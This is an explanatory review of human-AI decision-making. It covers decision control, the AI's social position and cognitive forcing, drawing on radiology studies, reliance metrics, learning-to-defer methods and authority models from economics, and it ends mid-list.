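# Decision control, social hierarchy and cognitive forcing in human-AI decision-making

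## What are decision control, social position and cognitive forcing?

In human-AI decision-making, an AI system offers a prediction or recommendation and a person chooses whether to follow it. People use this approach in healthcare, finance, criminal justice and hiring. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* that full automation in such fields often meets safety, ethical and legal objections, while purely manual work can be slow and inaccurate.

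Designers of human-AI decision-making systems have to settle decision control, social position and cognitive forcing. Decision control is the power to determine the final decision, which the person or the AI can hold alone or share. Social position is the AI's rank relative to the person, such as tool, subordinate, peer, expert or supervisor. A cognitive forcing function is a step at the moment of decision that makes people think before accepting an answer, such as making their own decision first or waiting.

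### A brain scan with a false alarm

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall that can burst) on twenty brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan once unaided and once with mdbrain, a commercial program that marks suspected aneurysms, with at least four weeks between the two readings. mdbrain gave at least one false alarm on ten of the scans, and the radiologists did not know what the researchers were testing.

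With the program, the three least experienced readers found every aneurysm, up from 69% without it, but its false alarms misled them. For vessels where the program raised a false alarm, they were certain there was no aneurysm in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the program, and they asked for a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of 9. The three most experienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings, with or without the program. Because each group had only three readers, the difference between novices and experts is tentative.

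Formally, the radiologist held all the decision control, since the program marked vessels and the radiologist chose the rating and the follow-up. But two of the readers said they would feel compelled to follow up on a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of a positive AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify any other view. The program therefore gained some real authority, meaning effective influence over the decision, without having any formal authority, meaning the right to decide. Designers can also divide control more finely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role: operator at the lowest level of AI autonomy, then collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

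The set-up arguably raised the program's social position from a plain tool to something closer to a colleague whose opinion needs an answer. The researchers used the program as "first reader", meaning that the radiologist looked at its marks before the original images, and they began by showing five correct detections to build trust in it. Seeing the marks first also worked against independent thought. A forcing function would have reversed the order by having the radiologist record a rating before the marks appeared.

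### Relying too much and too little

Overreliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes both from trust. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behavior, and a person can rely on a system without trusting it much, as the radiologists with legal worries would be doing. According to the review, agreement should not be treated as reliance either, because a person who agrees with a wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone. Kim and colleagues could distinguish agreement from reliance because they had each reader's unaided rating of the same vessel.

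Two rates measure these errors. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person replaces with a right one. The wrongful override rate, *w*, is the share of the AI's right answers that the person replaces with a wrong one. In a yes-or-no decision, the rate of overreliance is 1 − *c* and the rate of underreliance is *w*. With more than two possible answers, a person can reject a wrong answer and pick another wrong one, so 1 − *c* also counts some errors that are not overreliance.

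Much overreliance comes from automation bias, the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, cites this formal definition from Mosier and colleagues. Automation bias produces two kinds of error, which are also described in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong cue, as when a radiologist orders an MRI for a harmless loop in a vessel. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system gave no warning. The readers in Munich seemed at risk of omission errors as well, because many assumed that a commercial program must be tuned to catch nearly everything and worried little about aneurysms it might miss.

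*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) adds a distinction between weak and strong automation bias, based on what the person knows. In the weak form, the person follows the system without looking at easily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, the person has seen the contrary evidence but follows the system anyway because they trust it too much. A radiologist who orders a scan against their own judgment for fear of a lawsuit appears to show the strong form, but the cause is liability, which better-calibrated trust would not remove.

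Most of these systems are built in the hope of complementarity, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, physicians without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The combination scored well below the model alone, so it was not complementary. The paper also covers a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists, with 44% less reading work. The trial had no group in which the AI read alone, so it cannot show whether this combination was complementary.

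### Why a forcing function might work

The case for cognitive forcing rests on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic mode that uses rules of thumb (System 1) and a slow, analytic mode that takes effort (System 2). *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applies this theory to AI advice. People avoid the effort of checking each recommendation, so they form a general impression of how good the AI is and accept or reject its answers based on that impression. Adding an explanation does not necessarily help, because people may take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent without examining its content.

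A forcing function interrupts this habit at the moment of decision, unlike a training course, which tries to change how people think beforehand. Medicine used forcing functions before AI, such as checklists, a pause before the diagnosis (a "diagnostic time-out") and a requirement to explicitly rule out one alternative. Buçinca and colleagues list three versions for AI advice: the person decides before seeing the AI's answer, has to wait for it, or sees it only on request. They tested all three in an experiment about low-carbohydrate meals that used a simulated AI.

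One limit of the theory that matters for design is that more deliberation can only correct errors caused by too little deliberation. Sánchez reports that knowledge gaps contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do. A first-year resident who cannot tell a vascular loop from an aneurysm would probably gain little from being made to wait thirty seconds.

In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave argue that the two systems of intuition and deliberation no longer suffice, and they add a System 3, artificial cognition outside the brain. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting System 3's output with minimal scrutiny, overriding both intuition and deliberation. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes the supporting work as three experiments with more than 1,300 participants. If Shaw and Nave are right, a forcing function has to protect a person's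 first hunch as well as their slower reasoning, which favors designs that withhold the AI's answer until the person has given their own.

### Seventeen archetypes and seven dimensions

Researchers had long studied decision control, social position and cognitive forcing separately. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026), presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, combines them in one framework. It focuses on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and uses the term "archetype" for a recurring pattern of roles for a person and an LLM.

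The researchers searched two databases and followed up references to find the archetypes. They screened 263 papers and kept 113, all published between 2023 and 2025. A paper qualified if people worked with the LLM in a user study or if the system's designers intended people to review its output. Fully autonomous agents were excluded. One researcher drafted a code for the role the LLM played in each paper, and the team revised the codes over several rounds until they agreed on 17 archetypes. Medicine was the most common field, with 29 papers, and 48 of the 113 papers combined two or more archetypes.

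The team drew seven dimensions from the same material, each describing a choice that a designer has to make. Three of them are decision control, social position and "cognitive easing vs. cognitive forcing". The others are whether the LLM relies on its training or on outside sources, whether it narrows or widens the options, how it affects group dynamics, and whether it tends to agree or disagree with the user. Disagreement in the LLM's output is easy to confuse with cognitive forcing, which concerns the mental work left to the person. An LLM can contradict a user who then ignores the objection without thinking it through.

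Five of the archetypes show how far apart the settings can lie.

| Archetype | What the AI does | Decision control | Rank of the AI | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role taker | Answers in a persona, such as a doctor | Mostly the AI | Expert, by title | None |
| Judge | Rates an existing answer | Mostly the AI | Assessor of the work | None |
| Second opinion | Gives its own view of the same case | The person, unless the AI sorts the cases | Peer or consulted specialist | Only if the person answers first |
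| Counterargument | Argues for the next-best answer | The person | Challenger | High |
| Implicit reasoner | Points to what matters, gives no answer | The person | Tutor or tool | High |

Chappidi and colleagues place the role taker and the judge near the AI end of decision control, and the implicit reasoner near the human end. They class the implicit reasoner as forcing and the role taker as easing, and describe second opinion and counterargument as the more adversarial patterns. The remaining entries follow from their descriptions of each role.

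The role taker is among the most common archetypes because it needs only a short instruction, such as telling the model that it is a radiologist. The model then gives a diagnosis, which the human radiologist can sign off without further thought. The reviewed papers offer limited evidence that a persona reliably improves the answers, so an AI can be given an expert's title without becoming more expert. A judge would instead assess whether an existing finding, such as a mark from the aneurysm program, is accurate. In the literature, judges mostly grade the output of other models. A judge that assessed a radiologist's own report would be in the position of a supervisor.

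Much about a second opinion depends on whether the person or the AI goes first. If the radiologist reads the scan and then consults the AI, this is like asking a colleague about a borderline case. Chappidi and colleagues also describe a version in which the LLM goes first and determines which cases are difficult enough to need a person. The AI then controls which cases reach the radiologist, who still decides all of those.

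With a counterargument, the person usually has to record a decision first, and the AI then makes the best case for a different one. This closely matches the medical technique of ruling out an alternative. Its effectiveness depends on the quality of the arguments. Si and colleagues, whose experiment the study reviews, found that contrasting explanations reduced overreliance on wrong explanations, but that their LLM often struggled to argue the other side accurately. The technique also has a social drawback. Chiang and colleagues saw users treat an LLM "devil's advocate" as if it were a person, and suspected that feeling challenged made them less willing to discuss.

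The implicit reasoner withholds the most. It might direct the radiologist to the shape of a vessel at a branching point without giving a diagnosis. Only two of the 113 papers used it, one of them to teach students. In the other, Bo and colleagues found that the extra effort led people to discard the LLM's advice altogether, replacing overreliance with underreliance.

The framework only describes how researchers have used LLMs. Its seven dimensions come from thematic analysis, in which researchers code and group material by judgment, so another team could have chosen different ones. Chappidi and colleagues say that their list of archetypes is not exhaustive and covers only decisions with a clear output or a shared goal. They tested no users. Their one trial ran some of the archetypes as prompts on 100 radiology reports with GPT-4o and measured only the model's output. Nearly half of the models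 in the reviewed papers belonged to OpenAI's GPT series, mostly GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which newer systems have since overtaken. The roles probably still apply to newer models, but any accuracy figures attached to them probably do not.

### What each choice costs

A radiologist who makes the final decision can reject the AI's false alarms, but can also reject its correct findings. As the AI improves, the radiologist has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly overrule. Giving the AI the final decision protects its correct findings but means nobody corrects its false alarms, and it leaves open who is responsible for the outcome. European data protection law has a separate article on fully automated decisions.

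An AI's social rank is hard to set. If people regard it as an expert, they may follow its good advice more readily but check its bad advice less. Presenting it as a humble tool invites scrutiny, and perhaps neglect. People also disagree about what rank AI should have. Romeo and Conti cite research in which European Americans preferred to control AI and saw it as a tool, while Chinese participants cared more about connection with it and were more open to its autonomy.

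Cognitive forcing takes time and effort on every case, including the many in which the AI is right. The aneurysm program cut the average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds, and requiring radiologists to read each scan unaided first would reduce that saving. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to like such designs less the harder they had to think. The benefit of forcing also depends on decision control and social position. Forming an opinion first doesn't help a radiologist who feels unable to defend it against a positive AI finding.

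## When should the person decide, and when the AI?

Designers divide decision control between a person and an AI in four main ways. Most often the AI advises and the person decides every case, as the radiologists did with the aneurysm program. If the person has a veto instead, the AI's answer takes effect unless the person overrules it. A designer can also split the cases so that the person and the AI each decide the ones they are better at. In conditional delegation, people write rules in advance for when the AI's answer takes effect.

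If the person does nothing, the AI's answer goes through when the person has a veto, but has no effect when the AI only advises. Both arrangements need a person to look at every case, and in both the person can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Splitting the cases between the person and the AI, or writing rules, prevents this wherever the AI decides alone, but nobody catches the AI's mistakes there.

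### Levels of automation

Engineers worked on this question long before modern machine learning. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with automated machines, published a model with a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

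Their model also separated four stages of a task: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The aneurysm program, for example, automates much of the analysis and leaves the choice of follow-up to the radiologist. Parasuraman and his co-authors advised designers to choose the level of automation by looking first at its effects on the person, such as workload, complacency and loss of skill, and then at the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

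This gives designers a vocabulary and a checklist, but no way to calculate whether a person's veto makes decisions better or worse, or which cases should go to the person and which to the AI.

### What a veto does to accuracy

Three numbers determine how a veto affects accuracy: the correction rate *c*, the wrongful override rate *w*, and the AI's accuracy when working alone, *a*.

The AI is right in a share *a* of the cases, and the person leaves 1 − *w* of those answers standing, which yields *a*(1 − *w*) correct decisions. The AI is wrong in the remaining 1 − *a*, and the person fixes a share *c* of them, which adds (1 − *a*)*c*. So:

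accuracy with a veto = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. A reviewer catches half of its errors (*c* = 0.5) and wrongly overrules 6% of its right answers (*w* = 0.06), which fixes 50 cases and spoils 54. That leaves 896 right, so accuracy falls slightly, from 0.90 to 0.896. The reviewer is fairly good, but there are nine times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to fix.

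A veto raises accuracy only if the person fixes more answers than they spoil, which means (1 − *a*)*c* must be larger than *aw*. So *w* must be below *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*, a limit that falls quickly as the AI improves. In the table, *c* is fixed at 50%.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | A veto helps only if *w* is below | Accuracy with a veto if *w* is 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21.4% | 80.8% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 85.2% |
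| 90% | 5.6% | 89.6% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 91.8% |
| 98% | 1.0% | 93.1% |

The same reviewer adds almost eleven points to a weak AI and takes nearly five away from a very strong one.

The formula counts all errors equally, but some errors are often more harmful than others. Suppose the errors the reviewer fixes are twice as harmful as the ones they introduce, because the AI tends to miss tumors and the reviewer tends to order needless scans. The limit on *w* then doubles to about 11% for an AI that is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer in the example is worth having.

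*c* and *w* also change. The errors that remain in a better AI are probably harder to catch, which would lower *c*, and people who see it succeed may overrule it less, which would lower both *c* and *w*. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. These figures include both justified and mistaken rejections, so the drop could mean fewer corrections, fewer spoiled answers or both. Patient mortality did not change. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others accepted nearly all of them, so a single hospital-wide value for *w* would describe few radiologists.

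### Combinations compared with the better of the two

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured how the person, the AI and the combination each performed. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare experiments that used different measures, they expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations.

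People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the result mostly concerns advice and provides little evidence about other ways to divide control.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI did, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 on decisions with a fixed set of options and gained 0.19 on open-ended creation, although the gain was based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence, two of the most popular design ideas, made no significant difference.

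Two tasks in Vaccaro and colleagues' review may help explain this pattern. In an experiment that used the same interface and pool of participants for both tasks, the AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI.

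Because the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, the whole difference in the veto formula comes from *c* and *w*. To reach 90% on the birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, even if they never spoiled a right answer. If they corrected a third of its errors on the hotel reviews, they must have spoiled about 18% of its right answers. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' proposed explanation that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves.

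The average loss is less certain than the dependence on relative skill. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. A much larger update by the same group, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found the loss again. Across 1,955 effect sizes, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of these included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.35 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The 2024 analysis had covered mostly traditional AI, so generative AI does not seem to have removed the problem. Results varied greatly between experiments in both analyses.

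*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) is one of the exceptions. People alone answered 55.5% of its questions correctly. Working with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model Meta released in 2024, raised performance by 16 percentage points on average, and working with OpenAI's GPT-4o, also from 2024, raised it by 24. People with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and they improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. The large gap between the two models' solo performance shrank considerably when they worked with people, so ranking AI systems by solo accuracy can exaggerate how much the choice of system matters to a team. Newer models have since overtaken both, and according to the veto formula, people can add less to a more accurate model.

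### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better AI

Averages across experiments do not explain what goes wrong in a single decision. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first version 2023) studied this with an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Most of the radiologists were recruited through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The AI was CheXpert, an academic program from 2019 that gives a probability for each of several conditions.

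Each radiologist assessed cases with four sets of information: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and all three. They reported how likely each medical condition was and whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. "Accurate" here means close to the view of a panel of five experienced chest radiologists. The panel saw the clinical history, which CheXpert was never given.

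CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and CheXpert's fell by 18%. Yet their accuracy did not improve on average, and they worked about 4% more slowly. Seeing the clinical history reduced their deviation from the panel by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. The researchers estimated that an ideal combination of the two sources would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists.

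The average effect was flat because gains and losses canceled out. The AI's probabilities helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who had been uncertain on their own and hurt those who had rightly been confident that the patient was clear.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. They used an equation for the radiologist's final belief, in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that the condition is present):

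final belief = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × own belief

An ideal reasoner would set both weights to 1 and count only what the AI adds to their own reading. In the model that fitted best, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. A radiologist therefore multiplied the odds of disease by less than two when the AI's evidence should have multiplied them by ten. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting "automation neglect".

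Automation neglect alone could not have done harm, provided that the radiologists gave their own belief its full weight. Someone who moves in the right direction but not far enough changes a decision only when an ideal reasoner would change it too. The harm came from treating the AI's reading as independent of the radiologists' own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist looks closely at a cloudy patch and dismisses it, and the AI then gives a probability of 40% because of that same patch. The radiologist mistakes this for new evidence and becomes more worried. In 22.5% of the assessments, the evidence pointed one way if treated as independent and the other way once the radiologist's own reading was taken into account. In those cases, the AI's help made the radiologists less accurate.

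Fear of liability can make a radiologist unwilling to dismiss anything the AI has flagged, as two readers of the aneurysm scans said. This simpler explanation does not fit here, because the radiologists also lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a patient was clear.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, assuming that a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient. For cloudy areas in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100. Even if a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should take part in only 51% of cases, and in most of those they should work without seeing the AI's answer. If radiologists reasoned ideally, the best plan would send many more cases to a radiologist with AI help. The calculation treats one condition at a time and assumes that radiologists would read the same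 way if they knew the AI had already taken the clear cases. It also uses an AI from 2019, so the exact shares do not apply to a current system. Double counting could still occur with a better AI if it reads the same image as the radiologist.

### When good advice makes a decision worse

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) developed a general theory that covers this kind of double counting. They prove that, for common measures of error, the benefit of AI advice equals the value of the new information it contains minus a penalty for misusing it, so advice makes the decision worse when the penalty exceeds that value.

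One of their examples shows how much independence matters. A disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of true cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both do and their evidence is independent, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if the AI responds to exactly the same sign as the doctor, the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who doesn't know this would treat a patient who is very probably healthy.

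In their main model, the person and the AI estimate an unknown quantity, and each draws clues from a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person weighs the AI's estimate correctly for its quality but wrongly believes that none of its clues are shared. Three precisions describe how much information is available: τ₀ for what everyone knew beforehand, τ_H for the person's clues and τ_A for the AI's. Expected squared error is then:

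- 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) for the person alone
- 1/(τ₀ + τ_A) for the AI alone
- 1/T + 2λτ_A/T² for the person with the AI, where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The last term is the error that the overlap adds, and it is zero when λ is zero. Setting τ₀ and τ_H to 1 and the overlap to 0.67 gives the errors below.

| Precision of the AI (τ_A) | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | **0.500** | 0.511 | 0.769 |
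| 1.0 | 0.500 | **0.482** | 0.500 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.463 | **0.435** |

Advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse. When the AI is about as good as the person, the two together do better than either alone. When the AI is somewhat stronger, its advice still helps the person, but the AI does better alone. Under these settings, the combination is best only when τ_A is between 0.68 and about 1.10.

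The pattern changes with the overlap, which is the share of the AI's clues that are familiar to the person. If the overlap is less than half, advice always improves the person's decision, though a strong enough AI still does better alone. If it is more than three quarters (the exact limit depends on the person's skill), combining the person with the AI is never the best choice. The person should then decide alone until the AI becomes the better of the two, after which the AI should decide alone. Amin and colleagues expect the overlap to stay roughly constant as AI improves, because a stronger model draws more clues from the same accessible pool. New sensors or new kinds of data would change the overlap.

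Their conclusion that the AI alone eventually does best depends on people continuing to double count the evidence they share with it. In the model, a person who used the advice perfectly would always add something, and the AI should never decide alone. Training people to recognize shared evidence, or building AI to predict what people miss, would therefore extend the range in which people are useful. All this is theory, and the overlap still has to be measured in real fields. The radiologists counted some of the AI's evidence twice, like the person in the model, but they also gave it too little weight.

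### Sending each case to the better decider

If people misuse an AI's advice, one remedy is to stop giving it and divide the cases between the person and the AI instead. The best-known method, which machine learning researchers call learning to defer, trains an AI to answer some cases itself and pass the others to a human expert. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard version.

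1. Developers collect past cases, each with the correct answer and the answer the expert gave.
2. They build a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a "rejector", which looks at each case and chooses between the classifier and the expert.
3. They count one error whenever the chosen decider is wrong. If the rejector picks the classifier, only the classifier's mistake counts. If it picks the expert, only the expert's does.
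4. This count jumps between 0 and 1, so a computer cannot easily minimize it by small adjustments. Developers therefore train on a smooth substitute that treats "defer" as one more possible answer. Training raises the score of the correct answer on every case, and it raises the score of "defer" only on cases where the expert was right.
5. In use, the system defers whenever "defer" scores at least as high as every other answer.

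With enough data, this approaches the best possible rule, which is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right on this case as the classifier's most likely answer. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extends the rule to several experts, so the case goes to whoever is most likely to be right. If the radiologist gets 85% of such scans right, the radiologist decides when the classifier is 80% sure, and the AI decides when it is 95% sure.

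Dividing cases between an AI and an expert can produce more correct decisions than either would make alone. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of routine cases and 75% of unusual ones, the expert is right on 80% and 90%, and the two kinds are equally common. Alone, each is right 85% of the time. If the AI decides the routine cases and the expert decides the unusual ones, together they are right 92.5% of the time. The expert never sees the AI's answers to routine cases, so they can't replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

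Training a classifier first and comparing its confidence with the expert's afterwards can fail, as Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show with a small example in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. A classifier of limited capacity, trained alone, is fitted to keep average error low on all cases, including those the expert will handle. If it is trained together with the rule for deferring to the expert, it can specialize in the cases it will keep.

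Learning to defer requires a good estimate of the expert's accuracy, but *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) shows that the standard training can get this estimate wrong even when it assigns the case correctly. Experts are also expensive, so *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses a rule that defers only if the expert's expected advantage exceeds a set threshold.

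Human accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. They built a version of the method that uses the expert's recent record and sends fewer cases to someone whose accuracy has started to fall. It made better decisions than the standard method on everyday images, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts in these tests were simulated, though some followed the accuracy curves of real people. In a hospital, such a system could track a radiologist's accuracy only on the cases it passed on, and only after somebody had checked the answers.

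Responsibility, as well as accuracy, is a reason to keep a person in charge. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, argue that an AI cannot bear responsibility for harm, so people should set the goals and sign off on consequential decisions. Cases can still be divided between people and AI, and the paper recommends explicit thresholds for when to defer and when to override, but a person must answer for the cases the AI decides. Signing off may not give that person real authority over the outcome.

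### Rules written in advance

In learning to defer, an algorithm divides the cases between the person and the AI, whereas in conditional delegation people decide which kinds of cases they trust the AI with before it goes into use. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea for online moderation, where there are far too many comments for a person to review each one and a single mistake does little harm.

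In one design, a moderator searches for comments that contain a keyword and checks how the AI labels them. If the AI labels comments containing a particular insult well, the moderator adds that word to a list. The platform then acts on a comment only if it contains a listed word and the AI labels it toxic. It leaves other comments alone or sends them to another process, such as manual review. A plain keyword filter, which many moderators already use, would also remove harmless comments that contain the word.

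Lai and colleagues tested this with 240 online workers. They measured precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, and how many toxic comments the rules covered. The workers' rules made the AI more precise than it was alone. When the AI was trained on comments from the same community, the combination also beat keyword rules without AI, so it was complementary. With an AI trained on different data, the workers' rules still helped, but keyword rules without AI did better.

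Conditional delegation therefore seems to work best with an AI that is already fairly good. It also keeps human effort low, since people think hard once about a type of case instead of judging thousands of cases one by one. But the rules reflect how the AI behaved when people wrote them, so someone would have to recheck them when the model or a community's language changes.

### When the AI hands out the turns

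Modern AI agents can divide the work themselves, without a separately trained rejector or a list of rules. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how sensibly they do it. An AI and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze, and the team won as soon as either figure reached the target. Only one figure could move per turn, and the AI chose which. It could move its own figure or give the turn to the person, with or without suggesting a direction. The person could ignore a suggestion but could not claim a turn.

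The starting positions determined who should move. Either the AI's route was two steps shorter, the person's was, or the routes were equally long. The AI received a full description of the maze but no route lengths, so it had to work out who was closer. The prompt referred to the AI's partner as a "teammate" without identifying them as human.

The four models were OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, and Cohere's Command A+ and older Command R. Each first attempted 50 mazes alone. Four of the paper's authors then played 120 games each, for a total of 480, with 40 for each combination of model and starting position. The last three columns show how often the AI gave the person the first move.

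| Model | Mazes solved alone | AI's route shorter | Routes equal | Person's route shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three capable models kept the first move when the person had no advantage and usually gave it up when the person had one. In about a fifth of the games in which the person was closer, they still moved the AI's figure, which wasted a turn. Command R often involved the person, but no more often when doing so was useful. Counting how often each AI turns to people would therefore make Command R look like the most cooperative of the four, even though it could not tell who was better placed.

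Whenever a model left the first move to the person, it recommended where to go. This was reasonable in this game because the AI had information about the whole maze, while the person saw only the area around their figure. It is unclear whether the models would give directions as readily to a partner who had more information than they did.

Li and colleagues present their results as a description of these four models, not a general law. There were only four players, and they knew the purpose of the study. A maze also differs from most real decisions in that anyone with the map can calculate exactly who is better placed. A radiologist's advantage over an AI on a particular scan has to be estimated from past cases, and the estimate can be wrong.

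## Does having the final say give a person real control?

A person who can overrule an AI doesn't necessarily influence the outcome. In the aneurysm experiment, the radiologists made every decision, but some felt unable to dismiss a finding the program had marked. Economists had already studied this gap between authority and influence in bosses' relationships with their subordinates, and their models help explain when the final say is worth having.

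### How a subordinate gains real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) develops the distinction between formal and real authority to explain who actually decides in an organization. Shareholders, for example, often have little control over their board, and top executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate have to choose among several projects, and at first neither knows what any project is worth. Each can make an effort to find out. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. Some projects are bad enough that nobody wants to pick one blindly. If the boss has formal authority, there are three possible results:

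- If the boss is informed, she picks her favorite project, whatever the subordinate proposes.
- If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favorite and the boss approves it, because she would do worse by rejecting it or guessing.
- If neither is informed, they do nothing.

The subordinate therefore has real authority in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of cases, although the boss could overrule him in all of them. If the boss is informed 20% of the time (*E*) and the subordinate 90% of the time (*e*), the subordinate effectively decides 72% of cases and the boss 20%. The boss approves his proposals because that is her best choice given what she knows, not because she is careless.

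The boss tries less hard to become informed when the subordinate is more likely to be informed and has goals closer to hers. Suppose her favorite project is worth *B* to her, the subordinate's favorite is worth α*B* to her, and the subordinate has probability *e* of being informed. Her expected gain from being informed is then (1 − α*e*)*B*. With α at 0.9, this gain falls from 55% of *B* to about 15% as *e* rises from 50% to 95%. If an AI takes the subordinate's place, a person has less reason to check it as it becomes more accurate and its goals come closer to theirs.

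Real authority also shifts to subordinates when the boss is overloaded or a decision is urgent, because she has less time to become informed. Aghion and Tirole describe another arrangement, in which the subordinate acts without asking and the boss can stop the project later, though stopping it has some drawback for her. She then intervenes only if the project's harm outweighs that drawback. Fear of liability could be such a drawback for the radiologists who read the aneurysm scans.

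### Why a more reliable AI can get less attention

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model to a firm that has both a worker and an AI. The firm chooses which of them gets the final say. With probability *E*, the AI learns what every option is worth, without effort, and recommends the best one for the firm. The worker can learn this too, but only by making an effort, and wants something slightly different from what the firm wants. A truck driver, for instance, might prefer a route that passes a friend's town.

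The worker's attention declines in four steps:

1. Effort is worthwhile for the worker only if it changes what happens.
2. If the AI has the final say, the worker's effort matters only when the AI has found nothing. Being informed then gains the worker (1 − *E*)*b*, where *b* is the value of the worker's favorite option.
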